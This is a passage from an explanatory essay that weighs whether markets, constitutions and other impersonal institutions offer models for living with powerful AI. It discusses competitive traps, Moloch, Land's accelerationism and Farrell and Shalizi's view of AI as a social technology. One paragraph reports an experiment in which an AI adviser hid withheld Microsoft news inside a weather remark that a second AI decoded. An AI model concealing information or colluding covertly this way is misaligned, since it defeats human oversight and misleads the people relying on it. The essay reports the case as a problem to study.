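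Views about singletons also affect what people want governments to do now. In Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody controls superhuman AI, and Miller argued for decentralizing power and preserving human institutions. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky favors an international treaty that bans building a superintelligence. Miller believes that such a ban would make a singleton more likely, presumably because a secret project could get ahead while everyone else had stopped. His objection would be weaker if governments could verify the ban.

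### The comparison with the US Constitution

The paper's main model for a world of many AI systems is the United States Constitution. In the paper's account, the framers faced a version of the alignment problem because they had to create an institution much more powerful than any citizen and staff it with fallible people. James Madison wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He wanted a government that could control the governed but would also have to control itself.

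The framers of the US Constitution limited officials' powers, divided authority among the branches of government and the states, and gave these bodies reasons to resist one another, so that the system would not depend on perfectly virtuous leaders. Programmers apply a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, when they give software access only to what its job requires. Divided government is slow, but Foresight Institute counts the friction as a benefit because it reduces more serious risks. The framers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, not to design the best possible government. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing" and recommend it for AI, where they think avoiding the worst outcomes matters far more than choosing among the others.

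Duettmann uses the US Constitution to explain why such an arrangement can last. Each side in American politics might like to rewrite it, but a constitutional convention could leave either side with something much worse, so both put up with the present text. She calls the Constitution a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. This is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to, as neighboring countries may settle on a river as their border. Duettmann thinks voluntary dealing is becoming a Schelling point for civilization, because even someone who could gain by cheating today has an interest in rules that stop everyone else from cheating.

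Peterson and colleagues write that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, a period that includes more than seventy years of legal slavery and a civil war. Checks and balances protected people who held some share of power, which enslaved people did not. The precedent shows that a framework of mutual checks can last a long time, even while failing the people it excludes. With AI, much would depend on whether humans kept enough power to be included. Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge that the framers could draw on long experience of human nature and politics, whereas people have much less to go on with AI.

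### Markets under democratic government

Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion from economics and political science. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions even for a distant future with superhuman AI and settlements in space. They compare people who expect disaster with Marx, who was right that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating power but wrong to predict a crisis. The industrial countries responded with welfare states and new kinds of work that nobody could have foreseen, such as the ultrasound technician's job in the century after the coal miner's. This is only one success, however, and industrial workers could press for change by striking and, eventually, by voting.

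Their argument for markets does not require people to be good. A pencil maker who cares only about money still has to make something that customers want at a price they will pay. Two theorems of welfare economics make this precise. Under certain assumptions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, in which no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. A market can also reach any such outcome if people start with a suitable distribution of wealth. Goldstein and Salib infer that where the assumptions hold, even a superintelligent planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, and could at most run the economy more cheaply.

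The theorems don't rule out terrible outcomes. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would leave the owner with less. Goldstein and Salib therefore rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth and to step in when the theorems' assumptions fail, such as when one seller dominates a market. They expect some market failures to become rarer. If AI makes it cheap to find a trading partner, check the quality of goods and enforce a contract, people could make many deals that now cost too much to arrange.

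Because Goldstein and Salib tolerate selfishness, they disagree with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assumes that a good future needs some powerful agents who care about good things. They reply that well-governed markets would promote welfare even if people's values never improved. They add that "welfare" here means satisfying people's preferences. If friendship, art or pleasure matters in its own right, a market could be very efficient at giving people things that do them little good.

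Goldstein and Salib argue that AI participants do not threaten the basic mechanisms of a market. If AI systems do what their owners want, rich people could deploy more labor than others, but markets already accommodate a trader who uses algorithms to direct millions of stock transactions a day, and the law can punish the owner of an AI that misbehaves. Other AI systems may have goals of their own, and Goldstein and Salib would give these systems legal rights and duties.

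Goldstein and Salib find voting much harder. Producing an AI costs far less than raising a child, and its maker can choose its political opinions. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could win elections. They suggest remedies such as capping the AI share of the vote, limiting AI reproduction, and requiring new systems to vary randomly in ideology. They would put many of these rules in constitutions, where an ordinary majority could not change them. The problem affects markets too, because a government whose elections can be bought may not correct market failures.

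### What one good example can show

If civilization does serve people, then a system far more capable than a person need not harm them, but that doesn't show how often such systems turn out well. *Gaming the Future* contains some evidence that good outcomes are hard to achieve. It counts large institutions as superintelligences and argues that civilization has survived long exposure to them. But in discussing the Constitution, it says that history up to then suggested that large organizations with values unlike people's own oppressed human activity. On this account, people lived under badly aligned superintelligences for a very long time before they found ways to restrain them. They could keep trying because no empire or company ever gained permanent control of the world. A sufficiently capable AI might not leave them that chance. Peterson and colleagues also admit that institutions are no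 faster than people at tasks that can't be divided, so having survived institutions is only partial evidence that people would survive AI.

A hopeful writer can reply that every institution we could choose carries risks. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small, well-meaning group with a 20 percent chance of seizing power. Success would create a society with half the greatest value physically possible. If failure brings nothing, the plan is worth 10 percent of the maximum on average. Liberal institutions that are certain to achieve 45 percent are a much better choice, even though the group might achieve more.

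Goldstein and Salib made up these numbers to illustrate the reasoning, and the comparison depends heavily on the assumption of certainty. If liberal institutions had only a 20 percent chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, they would be worth 9 percent, slightly less than the seizure of power. The comparison therefore needs a reason to expect the institutions to keep working. The past success of markets provides one only if AI systems will share the features that made markets benign. At least four features seem important: voluntary exchange, rough parity of power, enforceable law, and people's limited ability to fake their motives.

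### Voluntary exchange

Trade tends to benefit both sides because either can refuse, but an AI that can break into computers may not need anyone's consent. *Gaming the Future* proposes better computer security as a defense. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program permits only what its specification allows, and seL4, the core of an operating system, has such a proof. The book argues that the attacker's intelligence then makes no difference, just as no genius can find an even prime number greater than two.

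The proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, and the paper acknowledges that a manufacturer might have built in a backdoor. The paper also argued in 2017 that an extra cost of 3 percent was enough to keep a security measure from spreading widely. It predicted that organizations would respond to a major attack by putting more effort into the familiar methods that had failed to prevent it.

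Security protects people from theft and sabotage, but not from bad bargains. An AI that understands a customer better than she understands herself might persuade her to accept a deal that harms her. Foresight Institute imagines giving each person an AI assistant that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. This could help a great deal if the assistant really acts in the customer's interest.

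### Rough parity of power

A participant who is small compared with everyone else has good reason to follow the common rules. Foresight Institute warns that this incentive could break down if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Duettmann adds that a single dominant actor can break the rules without fearing the response, and she wants other powers to combine against such an actor early. Her precedent is the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement that ended the Thirty Years' War and obliged certain powers to defend its terms when others broke them. Such an alliance works only while its members together are stronger than the power they oppose.

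Goldstein and Salib doubt that early leaders usually stay ahead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous initial advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. They also point out that no institution has ever had the uncontested economic and military dominance that some scenarios of permanent control assume. These are good reasons to expect ordinary monopolies to fade. But the American government helped end Standard Oil's dominance by breaking it up, which it could do because it was more powerful than the company.

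Even an AI much more capable than people might gain by trading with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write a hundred reports or make ten chairs, while a person can write one report or make one chair. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to make a chair, so it gains if it can trade five reports for a chair the person makes. The person gains as well, since an hour of writing would have produced only one report. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Foresight Institute cites it as a reason for AI systems to keep cooperating with people who are worse at everything.

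The example assumes that the AI respects the person's property. If it could take the workshop and the wood at little risk, it might gain more that way than by trading. Humans have generally taken what they wanted from wild animals. Foresight Institute accepts that people have committed atrocities against animals, and blames the lack of a voluntary framework between species. It argues that people, unlike animals, have a chance to set boundaries for the intelligences they create. People's safety would then depend more on those boundaries than on how useful people are as trading partners.

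Peterson and colleagues concede that civilization serves people only as long as they have skills or capital to trade, and they expect human skills to lose most of their economic value once AI generally surpasses people. They propose Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Because most people have no experience of managing such wealth, trusts would hold most of it and release it gradually. Someone would still have to enforce these claims against whoever reached the resources first.

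### Enforceable law

Traders keep their promises partly because breaking them can lead to court penalties and a damaged reputation. When an AI serves an owner, the law can hold the owner responsible. An AI with its own goals must have something a court can take away, so Goldstein and Salib want the law to give it rights as well as duties. They recognize that courts would also need a way to tell AI systems apart. If a system that commits fraud has a thousand identical copies, it is not obvious which of them a court should punish.

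Foresight Institute hopes software can help enforce agreements. Alice could instruct her AI agent to hand over her part of a project as soon as Bob's part arrives, and Bob could instruct his agent to do the same in reverse. Each could read the other's instructions before agreeing.

The DAO was an early attempt at this kind of arrangement on the Ethereum computer network. Hackers used a bug in its program to take about $60 million worth of the network's currency, which the program's rules, as written, allowed. The Ethereum community then changed the network's software to create a version in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues called this a "terrible precedent" because it meant that people could override the rules afterward. But without an override, the hackers would have kept the money. In such cases, courts can consider what the parties to a contract meant, which the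 program could not do.

### Limited ability to fake motives

No contract covers every situation, so people who make deals also have to judge each other's character. Emotions often show, shame discourages cheating, and employers avoid people with a reputation for breaking agreements. Foresight Institute attributes much of civilization's stability and productivity to these limits on deception. It expects AI systems with similar inner restraints to be difficult to build, and describes the "frightening" prospect of traders with an unlimited ability to deceive.

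In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, an AI system gave investment advice. It had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it was free to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it answered with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI system recovered the hidden information and used it to recommend an investment decision. This is a serious problem for a proposal in which AI systems keep each other in check, because people may not notice when the systems start working together. However, one demonstration does not show how often AI systems would do this in practice.

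The best reply is that AI systems could be easier to inspect than people. If two programs can examine each other's source code, each may be able to prove how the other will act. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that such programs might cooperate in situations where betrayal would normally be expected. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about their motives from those numbers.

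If AI systems learned to verify each other, they would still be unable to verify people. Foresight Institute warns that AI systems might then cooperate better than humans, because they could make binding commitments that humans cannot match. They might find other AI systems safer partners than people and make their most valuable agreements without us.

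## The alarmed reading that markets are already beyond human control

The hopeful argument relies on people's freedom to refuse a bad deal. Alarmed writers answer that a firm can be free to refuse and still go out of business if it does. Nobody in the pencil trade decided how much cedar forest the trade as a whole should cut. A sawmill owner who thinks it cuts too much can retire, but another mill will take the orders. If the owner instead pays for slower, more careful logging, cheaper mills may take them.

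Switching off a market economy isn't realistic. Most people in a modern economy eat food that strangers grew and shipped, and a government that stopped trade would have to feed them some other way. On this reading, no one chose the system or can stop it, and competition drives out those who put other values before profit.

### The competitive trap

In a **competitive trap**, each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if they all do it. Suppose ten firms share a river. Each can save 5 by dumping its waste instead of treating it, but each load dirties the water and costs every firm 1, including the one that dumped it. A firm that dumps alone gains 4. If all ten dump, each saves 5 but loses 10 to the damage, so each ends up 5 worse off than if none had dumped.

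| Firms that dump | Result for each firm that dumps | Result for each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +4 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 6 | −1 | −6 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 |
| 10 | −5 | – |

A firm ends up 4 better off by dumping, whatever the other firms do. With the other nine dumping, for instance, the tenth loses 9 if it doesn't dump and 5 if it does. All ten owners may understand the table and prefer its top row to its bottom row, but they will still dump if each decides based on their own firm's accounts.

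An agreement to treat waste is fragile for the same reason, because each of the ten firms can gain 4 by cheating while the others keep their word. Setting a good example is expensive too. Two firms that treat their waste while the other eight dump lose 8 each, instead of the 5 they would lose by dumping too. A fine of more than 4 per load would end the dumping, and every owner would have a reason to vote for it, but someone outside the competition would have to collect it.

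### Selection among firms

The trap assumes that owners work out which choice earns them more, but selection can produce the same result even if none of them do. Suppose each firm on the river earns 10 a year before any dumping, and closes if its earnings fall below 5. While five firms dump, the other five earn exactly 5 and survive. When a sixth firm starts dumping, the four that still treat their waste earn 4 each and close. New firms replace them and copy the survivors' methods. Soon all ten dump, and each earns 5, just enough to stay open.

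Over time, the ten surviving firms behave as if they had chosen profit over the river, whatever the people in them wanted. Some of the owners may dislike the dumping, and others may have started it from habit or by accident. Someone who arrived at this point would see only these ten firms, because the four that refused to dump are gone, and might conclude that the owners care only about profit.

This depends heavily on how close the firms are to going out of business. If a firm could survive on earnings of 1, a single owner could go on treating waste while the other nine dumped theirs. Selection should therefore be strong where profit margins are thin and much weaker where firms have money to spare.

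### What holds the traps back

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander uses Moloch, a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem, as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He imagines a country where people must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or criticizes the rules. All the citizens would like to stop, but none can safely stop first. Alexander uses the demon as a figure of speech to draw attention to how little such a system resembles an agent.

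Markets are only one of Alexander's fourteen examples, which also include arms races, cancer, and rats on a crowded island that give up art to spend more time looking for food. In his capitalism example, a sweatshop owner would like to pay his workers more, but his rivals would undercut him. Most of the people in Alexander's account are trapped in this way, and would accept a better arrangement if they could count on everyone else to accept it too.

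These traps seem common, so Alexander asks why life isn't already much worse. One reason is that people sometimes have more resources than they need to survive, which leaves room for art and kindness. Another is that cruelty has physical limits, since even a slave owner who cares only about output gets less work from starving people. Laws, customs and friendships also let people coordinate. The last restraint, which hopeful writers emphasize, is that firms have to satisfy customers and workers.

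Alexander illustrates the limits of this last restraint with a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. The owners can't let the quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying the coffee, and they can't treat workers too badly, or the workers will leave. But a new pesticide might raise the yield and make customers sick without their knowing why. The owners would also have less reason to treat workers well if a baby boom left five people competing for every job, or if a machine could pick the coffee. And if the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird, the customers and workers may not care. Alexander concludes that markets serve people well only while giving people what they want is profitable, and he expects new technology to keep creating ways to profit without doing so.

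His remedy is a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good. Peterson and colleagues want to avoid such a singleton because they fear a single ruler with the wrong goals more than they fear uncontrolled competition, which he considers the greater danger.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post that answers the essay point by point, argues that real people escape such traps more often than the theory predicts. In the country with the electric shocks, someone could admit to hating the rules over dinner with relatives, who would not really kill a family member. The relatives could then talk to their friends, and the system might break down. Businesses also cooperate, as when the rival payment companies PayPal and X.com merged in 2000 instead of fighting until one failed. Competitors also deal with each other repeatedly, so they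 can punish anyone who cheats.

The ten firms on the river could do better if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose six of them agree to treat their waste while the other four keep dumping. Each of the six loses 4, instead of the 5 it would lose if everyone dumped. If one of them leaves, the remaining five have nothing to gain by continuing, so they may all go back to dumping. The firm that left would then lose 5 instead of 4, so a firm that expects this has a reason to stay.

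Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In another of Alexander's examples, which Nintil repeats, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each polluting farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If nobody uses a filter, nobody makes a profit. An agreement to use filters leaves its members better off only if more than 300 farms join. That many owners can't simply meet and watch each other, as six can, so they need something closer to a government.

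Nintil also objects that some sweatshop owners may not be trapped at all. They may not care much about their workers, in which case the bad conditions come from their preferences rather than a failure to coordinate. Talk of traps can excuse these owners, who are hard to tell apart from the reluctant ones because selection makes both run their factories the same way.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

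Alexander cares about the wishes of the people in his traps, but the British philosopher Nick Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, described a process in which human wishes are mostly irrelevant. "Teleological identity" means that capitalism and AI are heading toward the same end, and Land said that this had been his only real question for twenty years. He noticed that people who study markets and people who build self-organizing machines keep arriving at the same ideas. One term he listed is "catallaxy", the word Hayek proposed for the market order.

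In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that the defining feature of capitalism is positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, whereas Hayek thought that markets correct themselves by negative feedback, as a thermostat does. Land writes that humanity is this runaway process's "temporary host, not its master". The philosopher Lê describes a more concrete mechanism in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Competition forces producers to spend most of their profits on better machinery instead of on themselves. The machinery brings in more profits, which pay for still more machinery, so equipment that was supposed to help provide what people want becomes the purpose of the economy.

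Both kinds of feedback can operate at once. A tin shortage can push the price up until users cut back, while the canning industry as a whole doubles in size every twenty years. Hayek's account therefore doesn't rule out Land's. But an economy can grow quickly without people losing influence over it, so growth alone doesn't prove Land's claim.

*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Nick Land's thought, explains that for Land its title would be a literal statement of identity and close to a tautology. This makes the claim less impressive than it sounds. Land also writes that anything able to keep speeding up social and technological change must be capital. If so, a state laboratory that had never sold anything would count as capital once it built an advanced AI, and no possible event would be evidence against the theory.

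Unlike the other writers here, Land welcomes the process. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have taken up his ideas. In the interview, Lê compares politics to an AI safety project, because governments try to regulate or abolish capitalism as safety researchers try to control AI. Land agrees that the two are at least strongly analogous, and he hopes both efforts fail.

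### Financial markets as a rogue AI

*Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of the 2017 book *WTF?* by Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of technology books, focuses more narrowly on financial markets. O'Reilly thinks these markets have become disconnected from the ordinary trade in goods that they once supported. He calls them a hybrid AI because people and algorithms set prices together. By his account, programs make more than half of all stock trades. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, they helped cut the value of American shares by nearly a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, though much of that value returned within minutes.

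O'Reilly worries less about malfunctions like that one than about the goal the system pursues when it works normally, which he calls its fitness function. After the Second World War, Western governments aimed for full employment. When this led to inflation, they switched in the 1970s to keeping inflation low. Companies meanwhile adopted their own goal. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a business's only social responsibility was to make profits. Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned in a 1976 paper that managers might look after themselves instead of the owners, and companies took this as a reason to pay managers mostly in stock. In 1981, Jack Welch announced that General Electric would sell or close any unit that wasn't first or second in its market and growing faster than the market. O'Reilly dates the start of the machine's takeover to this announcement.

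Since then, he argues, the share price has overridden everything else. He cites the economist William Lazonick's finding that between 2004 and 2013, Fortune 500 companies spent 51 percent of their profits on buying back their own shares and paid another 35 percent in dividends, which left 14 percent to invest in the business. Chief executives who resist the pressure can be sued or lose their jobs. O'Reilly retells the story of one who wept as she described how investors had forced her to give up her social goals.

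O'Reilly's *What'd I miss?* admits that calling capital markets "the first rogue AI, hostile to humanity" is an extravagant claim. The history he tells supports a milder one. In it, named people persuaded others of a bad idea over about eleven years, and O'Reilly writes that "we chose it ourselves". Executives in his account are partly coerced and partly complicit. If people chose the markets' goal, they might be able to choose a different one, though those who profit from the current goal would resist.

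O'Reilly's counterexamples also count against the stronger claims about selection. REI, a customer-owned outdoor retailer, returns its profits to its customers and has grown faster than its publicly traded competitors. Vanguard, which is owned by the funds it manages, keeps its fees low and had more than $4 trillion under management when O'Reilly wrote. Both have to compete for customers, but neither has outside shareholders who can punish it for caring about something other than the share price. So at least some of the pressure O'Reilly describes comes from who owns a company, which laws and founders can change, rather than from competition itself.

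### The economic superorganism

*Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) makes the broadest criticism, covering the world economy and the energy and materials it consumes. Nate Hagens, an educator who hosts a podcast on energy and the environment, says that families, firms and states organize themselves around profit and have handed their collective decisions to the market. The market does not account for the effects of growth on forests, water and climate. He calls the result a superorganism. He thinks it must also keep growing, because banks create the money they lend but not the money needed to pay the interest. This last point is doubtful, since banks can spend the interest they receive and borrowers can earn it back.

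Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on catastrophic risks, blames the structure of institutions more than greed. In his example, even an agency that fights world hunger may favor fertilizers and pesticides that damage topsoil and kill pollinators, because its budget for the next year depends on how many people it can show it fed. Nobody in the agency needs to want this damage. The work is too complicated for anyone to watch all of it, so each group watches the part it is judged on. Hagens and Schmachtenberger think AI will make this worse by making people much better at reaching goals that are too narrow.

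Schmachtenberger also applies selection to whole cultures. In a thought experiment, he imagines a people who believe in the spirit of the buffalo and will not castrate one, yoke it to a plow and whip it all day. Neighbors who will do this grow more food, raise more children and survive more bad winters. Eventually everyone plows, because those who refused have lost their land or died out. He says such a technology becomes "obligate". The participants are mildly complicit, since each pursues reasonably well a goal that leaves too much out.

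The example also shows that little of his argument is about markets, since the people with the plow win without buying or selling anything. If he is right, rival planned economies would have the same problem.

### The market for dangerous AI

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, credits markets with making most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings. It recommends markets for nearly everything, but makes an exception for superintelligence because the danger from it combines the features that make an externality hard to deal with. An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not included in the price.

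The essay begins with a noisy bakery. Customers may dislike the noise, but buying one loaf elsewhere won't reduce it, so they buy from whichever bakery is cheapest. The few people who live next door can bargain with the baker or move away. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a city government can measure the pollution and limit it. If the pollution is global, governments have to agree with each other. If the harm comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. Regulation is even harder if people disagree about whether the "pollution" is harmful and few politicians understand it. According to the essay, the risk that AI will destroy humanity is global, delayed and disputed, while the profits are immediate and could run to trillions of dollars.

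Competition discourages companies from slowing down, because each expects a rival to overtake it. Employees know that their company can replace them. If a researcher does 100 units of work a year and a replacement would do 95, quitting reduces the company's output by only 5 units a year. According to the essay, even someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone can use this reasoning to justify staying. An industry could therefore race toward a disaster that everyone in it foresaw and would have given up a lot to avoid.

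The argument that people are replaceable is strongest for an ordinary employee. It is weaker for a chief executive, who decides how a company spends billions of dollars and whose successor might decide differently. It is also weaker when many people act together, because a company that lost its hundred best researchers at once could not replace them with others almost as good.

Surprisingly for a defender of free markets, the author suggests letting AI companies collude, since a cartel would innovate less and so reach superintelligence later. Adam Smith complained about such collusion, saying that people in the same trade rarely meet without conspiring against the public, usually to raise prices. The author admits that the companies might become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. Like the firms on the river, each would also be tempted to cheat, and a company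 outside the agreement would gain the most.

### Whether a system beyond control works against people

All these writers give reasons to think that nobody steers the economy as a whole. Read believed that too, but he still thought the economy served people well.

Competition can force people to do useful things, just as it forces them to do harmful ones. Suppose a new method saves the firm that adopts it 5 and also makes the river cleaner, which is worth 1 to each of the ten firms. A firm that adopts the method alone gains 6, and when all ten adopt it, each gains 15. An owner who would rather keep the old method faces as much pressure as the owner who would rather not dump. The owners have no more control than before, but this time the result is good. To show that markets work against people, alarmed writers would have to show that harmful shortcuts are more common than useful methods, or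 matter more. The long fall in poverty suggests that useful methods have so far been very common, at least for the people the figures cover.

The difficulty of shutting markets down is ambiguous for a similar reason. Lenin's government suppressed most private trade after the Russian Revolution, then allowed some of it again in 1921, during a famine. Land mentions this episode to Lê as a sign that capitalism reasserts itself, but trade returned because people needed to eat. A system can be hard to stop because its makers have lost control of it or because stopping it would hurt the people who depend on it, and the second reason is hardly evidence of hostility.

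The claim that markets are beyond human control is also too strong. Governments have banned the trade in slaves, taxed tobacco heavily and broken up Standard Oil. The economist's own essay cites the clean air and water in nearly all the cities of rich countries. O'Reilly's history describes two times when governments changed the goal of a whole economy. The second was the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation, which succeeded but brought very high interest rates and unemployment. This control was crude and had unwanted side effects, but markets would not have responded at all if they were beyond human control.

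Land concedes to Lê that China was extraordinarily good at preventing capitalism until a century of foreign humiliation broke its resistance, and that its present government is still looking for ways to lock capitalism down again. He also says he feared for some time that politics was destroying capitalism in the West, though someone who believes humanity is only a temporary host should have had little reason to fear this.

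### Competition between states

The alarmed reply is that states compete too. Land traces the origin of capitalism to the rival cities of northern Italy. An engineer with a new weapon could offer it to several cities, and any that bought it gained an advantage, so no city could safely turn such people away. Land argues that capitalism has always spread because people cannot agree, and that a government can contain it only while no rival would gain by leaving it unrestrained.

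The table for the ten firms also applies here. A fine of more than 4 stops the dumping if one government rules the whole river. If each firm is in a different country, each government has to decide whether to fine its own firm, and its country does 4 better if it doesn't. The governments are then in the same trap as the firms, and there may be no one above them to collect a fine. Alexander gives the example of governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business. He applies the same reasoning to a country that tries to wall itself off and keep markets subordinate to human interests. Its neighbors do not, so it must spend more and more on the wall, join the competition, or lose.

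He considers the idea that a single absolute ruler could escape the trap, since a monarch has already won every competition. He grants that this might replace the trap with a tyrant like Stalin. It probably wouldn't work anyway, because a monarch needs generals and officials who could serve someone else, and so has to keep competing for their support. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but people inside it would still compete for control.

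The reply shows that national control is insecure, but it predicts a worse world than the one we have. Competition makes states and professions worse, but not necessarily as bad as they could be. Countries have long competed for business without abolishing their taxes, and none spends everything it has on its army. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) points out that most governments are corrupt only to a limited extent, and that states which seize most of the available wealth are rare. It also reports that scientists have begun to challenge the poor statistical methods that Alexander thought their incentives would protect.

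With AI, going part of the way could cause a disaster. States built and kept nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy each other's cities, though all would be safer if none had any. Yet they did not let companies sell plutonium freely. The number of competitors may matter more than their intentions, and attempts to slow AI development in 2026 involve only a few leading companies and governments. That is much closer to ten firms on a river than to a thousand farms on a lake, although a country that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals has far more than 4 to gain by cheating.

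## The view that AI is the latest of several impersonal systems

A government, like a market, is a huge system that no one person understands or fully controls, though most of the alarmed accounts treat it as something outside the market that might restrain it. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a short essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the newest member of a family that includes markets, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi is the statistician who estimated how long an economic plan would take to compute. They argue that people have lived with the older systems for centuries, and that the useful question is how language models will change those systems.

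The title refers to a joke among people who follow AI. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in a 1931 novel by H. P. Lovecraft, servants who rebelled against the aliens that made them. A popular drawing shows one behind a human mask with a smiley face attached. Farrell (2023) explains the parts in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay. The monster is the raw model, which predicts the next words of a text. The mask is further training that makes it sound like a person, and the smiley face is a round of rewards that discourages things like racist abuse. Many people who share the drawing mean that AI may rebel too. For Farrell, what lies behind the mask is an enormous amount of condensed human writing, and something similar lies behind a price or a tax form.

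### Systems that summarize

Each of these systems makes a large body of knowledge usable by discarding most of it.

| System | What it draws on | The summary | What the summary can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | What buyers and sellers know about their own affairs | Prices | Why something is scarce |
| Bureaucracy | The circumstances of particular people and places | Categories and rules | Whatever fits no category |
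| Electoral democracy | Citizens' experiences and opinions | Votes and polls | Whether people hold a coherent opinion at all |
| Language model | Text that people have written | Predicted text | Things that people rarely write about |

Farrell takes his account of prices from Hayek and relies on James Scott for bureaucracy. Scott described how officials replaced detailed local knowledge with crude categories that let them see and tax a population. He deplored the results but accepted that a large democracy needs such categories. Before these systems existed, people mostly dealt with people they knew, and might have had no way to work with a stranger from a village twenty miles away.

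The writer Ted Chiang compared language models to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. Farrell answers that prices, categories and polls arguably lose just as much detail.

Some people can also profit at others' expense from what a summary leaves out. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of grain grades in nineteenth-century Chicago, which let buyers trade wheat without inspecting it. Suppose that top-grade wheat must score at least 80 out of 100 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while wheat that scores from 60 to 79 sells for 80 cents. The owner of a grain elevator buys a bushel that scores 90 from one farmer and a bushel that scores 70 from another, for $1.80 in total. He mixes them into two bushels that score 80 and sells those for $2.00. He makes the extra 20 cents because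 wheat that scores 90 sells for the same price as wheat that scores 80. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were robbing them, but they had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked merely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them.

### The Singularity as history

Believers in a coming Singularity expect machines to become far more intelligent than people and to change human life beyond prediction. Shalizi's blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that this has already happened, in the industrial revolution. (An event in our past light-cone is one that could already have affected us.) Shalizi found the expected signs of a Singularity in that period. Technology grew so fast that even geniuses failed to forecast it, distance mattered much less, and people's minds and societies changed profoundly. Markets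 and bureaucracies became "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that kept drawing more of the world into themselves. Shalizi called this tendency a "drive" only for lack of a better word, since "purpose" would make the systems sound too human.

In 2010 he dated the end of the Singularity to 1918. The 2026 essay describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still going on. The later description fits the argument better, because people can govern a process only while it continues.

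Farrell concludes that anyone who understands this history will stop worrying about a future Singularity. This does not follow, because one upheaval does not rule out another of a different kind, and Shalizi's list omits machines that can outthink people, which believers in the Singularity care about most. The history is better evidence that people have long feared huge, incomprehensible systems, and that earlier generations found ways to live with them that may still be useful.

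### Setting the systems against each other

Farrell and Shalizi agree with the hopeful writers that people benefit enormously from markets, and with the alarmed writers that markets can crush people without anyone intending it. Unlike either group, they recommend setting the systems against each other. In a passage that DeLong reproduces in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, they write that people keep some freedom this way. Bureaucracy limits the market, democracy holds bureaucrats to account, and markets and bureaucracies limit what a majority can do. For example, an inspector can stop a factory from poisoning a river, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint a corrupt inspector. A majority that wants to seize the shops of an unpopular minority may have to find officials who will break their own rules.

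This resembles the American framers' plan for dividing power, but it counts the market among the systems that limit others and must be limited themselves. It gives no general rule about which system should prevail. DeLong also quotes an earlier passage in which Shalizi says that the remedy is sometimes more use of markets and sometimes less, and that many experiments will fail.

Brad DeLong, an economic historian, thinks Farrell and Shalizi are too pessimistic. He considers the harm only a third of the story, because the systems also make people collectively far more productive and more intelligent. Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agree that people cannot do without these systems. He wanted to move the debate away from whether AI will kill everyone or make everything wonderful.

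A more serious objection is that the systems may not be equally powerful. From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023) argues that the market has dominated the other two since the 1970s. It says that governments adopted the methods of private companies, and voters learned to choose between parties as customers choose between products. If so, the market became dominant as the other systems came to work more like it. The market still has limits, but a government agency that judges itself by commercial standards may be slow to notice when those standards cause harm.

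### Slow AI and Weyl's warning

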